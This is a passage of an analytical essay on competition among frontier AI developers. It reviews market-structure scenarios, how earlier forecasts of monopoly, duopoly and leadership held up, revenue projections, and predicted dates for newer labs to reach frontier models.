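A two-developer frontier belongs in the right-hand column. Brent Crude AI may leave room for fewer firms than Big AI. In the earlier Cournot example, the same revenue and costs left room for two firms when their models were identical and five when they were not. Big AI would have only two firms only if its development costs were much higher, which they might be, since escalating costs define that scenario. Gahntz thinks Big AI is the only scenario that could justify the frontier labs' valuations, because the labs would earn the profits of an oligopoly.

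The market in 2026 was somewhere between the two, since customers switched suppliers as easily as they would with a commodity but still paid a large premium for Anthropic's models.

Gahntz gives no probabilities, dates or numbers of firms, so events can't prove the four scenarios wrong. The scenarios are more useful for policy than as forecasts. Some measures, such as making it cheaper to change cloud provider, would help in nearly all of them, and chip and computing suppliers do well in every one.

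### Earlier predictions and what happened

When Vipra and Korinek warned of natural monopoly in 2023, OpenAI was alone at the frontier. A year later, five other developers had joined it. The warning had no deadline, so it may yet come true, but it would have been wrong as a forecast for the next two years. *Neural Network Effects*, from the Institute for New Economic Thinking, later warned that the market could "tip" towards monopoly or oligopoly, which covers most of the possible outcomes.

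Anthropic made a bolder prediction in a pitch to investors, quoted by AIwire (2023). It expected the companies that trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 to be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". The prediction has partly held up so far, though those later cycles have barely begun. Moonshot matched the best models of 2025 by July 2026, so catching up with them was possible. But the three companies that led at the end of 2025 are the same three that clearly pass the six-month test now, and no other company has taken first place.

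Forecasts of which developer would lead have a mixed record. In the spring of 2025, traders in Manifold's *Which AI will be the best at the end of 2025?* gave Google 34 per cent, OpenAI 25, xAI 14, Anthropic 10 and Meta 7. By December, the market had Google at 82 per cent and Anthropic at 1. The market used a leaderboard of people's preferences, but OpenAI led on the ECI on the last day of the year. A trader who understood the industry well could therefore have bet on the wrong developer by having a different test in mind.

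A January 2026 forecast by the forecasting company FutureSearch did well. *Top Frontier AI Labs and Models in 2026* ranked five American developers on models, data, compute, talent and automated research. Google had the best average rank, at 2.0, against 2.6 for Anthropic and 2.8 for OpenAI. FutureSearch nonetheless picked Anthropic to be first at the end of the year, because it gave more weight to talent and automated research, and put xAI and Meta at the bottom. In early December Anthropic was level on the ECI and ahead on both the Artificial Analysis index and revenue. The forecast had Google and OpenAI tied for second, which overrated Google.

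The spring 2026 claims of a duopoly did worse. In April, *The Two-Horse Race* argued that the contest had narrowed to Anthropic and OpenAI and that everyone else was quickly running out of time to catch up. In May, Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) agreed that only those two were setting the pace. It considered Google a surprising failure but did not count it out, and it saw no obvious reason to expect a cutting-edge model from Meta. It put the Chinese developers about eight months behind, too far to matter much. Noah Smith was also worrying about Anthropic and OpenAI at the time.

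By the six-month test there were seven frontier developers on 1 May, the highest number on record, and the count was two for only five weeks that summer. The essays had a real basis, because Anthropic and OpenAI had the coding tools that businesses were paying for and Google's weren't popular even with its own engineers. But they wrongly treated a few months of better products as a lasting lead in capability. Second Thoughts' narrower prediction, that at least one of the two companies would stay in front for the next few years, has held up so far.

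*El duopolio de la IA*, a column in the Mexican newspaper Ovaciones, gave OpenAI 35.2 per cent and Anthropic 30.6 per cent of the American business market in March 2026, and concluded that the two took two of every three dollars. The figures match Ramp's, which count paying firms rather than dollars, and many firms paid both companies, so they don't support that conclusion. The column also expected the gap between the pair and the rest to widen, since leaders collect more customers, data and capital.

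By August, the opposite view was popular. Axios reported that SpaceX and Meta had returned to the top group, with Grok 4.6 about level with GPT-5.6 Sol on the Artificial Analysis index, and that Google looked vulnerable after losing its chief scientist and other senior researchers. On the ECI, Grok 4.6 was just outside the six-month limit. Musk predicted that Grok 4.7 would beat every model then available. By late November, the doubts had shifted from Google to SpaceX.

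Revenue has been just as hard to predict. Anthropic reached its end-of-2026 target of $30 billion in annualised revenue eight months early, while OpenAI missed its internal targets, according to Axios. But among some 120,000 companies whose spending the model marketplace OpenRouter tracks, Anthropic's share of spending on the two developers fell from three quarters to about half in the nine months to September, Hindustan Times reported.

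Forecasters have been much better at predicting technical progress. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecasts for that year were about right on tests of research engineering and hard mathematics, and fairly close on computer use and software repair. They missed badly only on a cybersecurity test, where models scored 20 percentage points higher than expected. One company's delay barely changes the best score, which depends on every company's efforts, but it can change who holds that score if a rival releases a model first.

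### Looking ten years ahead

At half-year intervals from December 2023 to December 2026, the number of frontier developers was 1, 3, 6, 3, 3, 2 and 3, using the lowest figure for the last date. Always guessing "no change" is a simple test of how hard this number is to forecast. That guess would have been wrong by an average of 1.7 developers over six months and 1.8 over a year. The error hardly grows over the longer period because the number has so far fluctuated around an average of three rather than drifting away from it.

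The membership has changed less than headlines suggest. OpenAI is in all seven counts. Since June 2024, Anthropic has been in every count and Google has missed only June 2026. The reversals have mostly changed the order of those three. Turnover is fast below them. DeepSeek, Microsoft and xAI all entered the count in late 2024 and left it within six months.

This is a reason to distrust any ten-year forecast that depends on who is ahead today, including forecasts of a duopoly that name the two companies. It is a weaker reason to distrust forecasts of how many companies will remain. But the whole record covers only three years, when investors were willing to pay for almost anything. There was no severe bust, and AI had only just begun to feed back into AI research. Either could change the level of concentration itself, which would make the swings of 2024 to 2026 a poor guide. *Today's AI buildout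 is just a supercharged Cloud 2.0* (Albergotti, 2025) describes an interview in which Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, raised another possibility. He said one model would win outright if it were the most widely used in the world, saw all the data and learned continuously from it. He thought this extremely unlikely, and it hasn't happened yet.

Goldman Sachs, the lead bank on Anthropic's listing, projects that the company will have revenue of $636 billion in 2030, while William Blair, a bank not involved in the listing, projects $414 billion. OpenAI has told investors it is aiming for $446 billion that year, according to Mint's *Anthropic's giant IPO puts the heat on OpenAI*. The two companies' combined revenue would then be between $860 billion and $1.08 trillion. By the Cournot formula, a market that size has room for three developers if each spends no more than about $96 billion to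 $120 billion a year on development. That is roughly four times Anthropic's recent rate of research spending, a level the company would reach in about a year at its recent pace of growth. The forecasts come from companies selling shares and the banks that follow them, and they leave out Google and all other developers.

FutureSearch's *The Neolabs Are a Bet Against Superintelligence* is the closest thing to a defined forecast for the 2030s. It estimated when six young companies with famous founders would first have a frontier model, giving ranges from the 10th to the 90th percentile. It defined a frontier model as one in the top five on a recognised index or, for a lab that doesn't release models, one that independent experts credibly judge to be of that class.

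| Company | Computing power, end of 2028 (median) | First frontier model (median) | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence | 0.29 gigawatts | April 2031 | November 2027 to July 2039 |
| Reflection AI | 0.12 | October 2031 | June 2028 to never |
| Thinking Machines | 0.9 | January 2032 | July 2028 to June 2041 |
| Ineffable Intelligence | 0.16 | October 2036 | August 2029 to never |
| Discovery Loop | 0.21 | January 2038 | June 2029 to never |
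| AMI Labs | 0.028 | June 2039 | September 2030 to never |

FutureSearch compares these with the ten gigawatts that OpenAI's Stargate project is heading towards, and thinks the newcomers obviously have little chance of competing for the most advanced AI. It expects OpenAI or Anthropic to build superintelligence before any newcomer has a serious model. It thinks investors in the newcomers are betting that AI won't speed up AI research.

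Its dates are less gloomy than that and imply that Safe Superintelligence, Reflection and Thinking Machines each have at least an even chance of a top-five model by January 2032. The chance that at least one of them succeeds is at least 50 per cent, and would be close to 90 per cent if their outcomes were independent, which they aren't entirely. But a top-five model needn't be within six months of the best, so a newcomer could enter the top five in 2031 while only two developers remained at the frontier. In the autumn of 2026, a score of 54 was enough for fifth place on the Artificial Analysis index, and by November the leader had 65.
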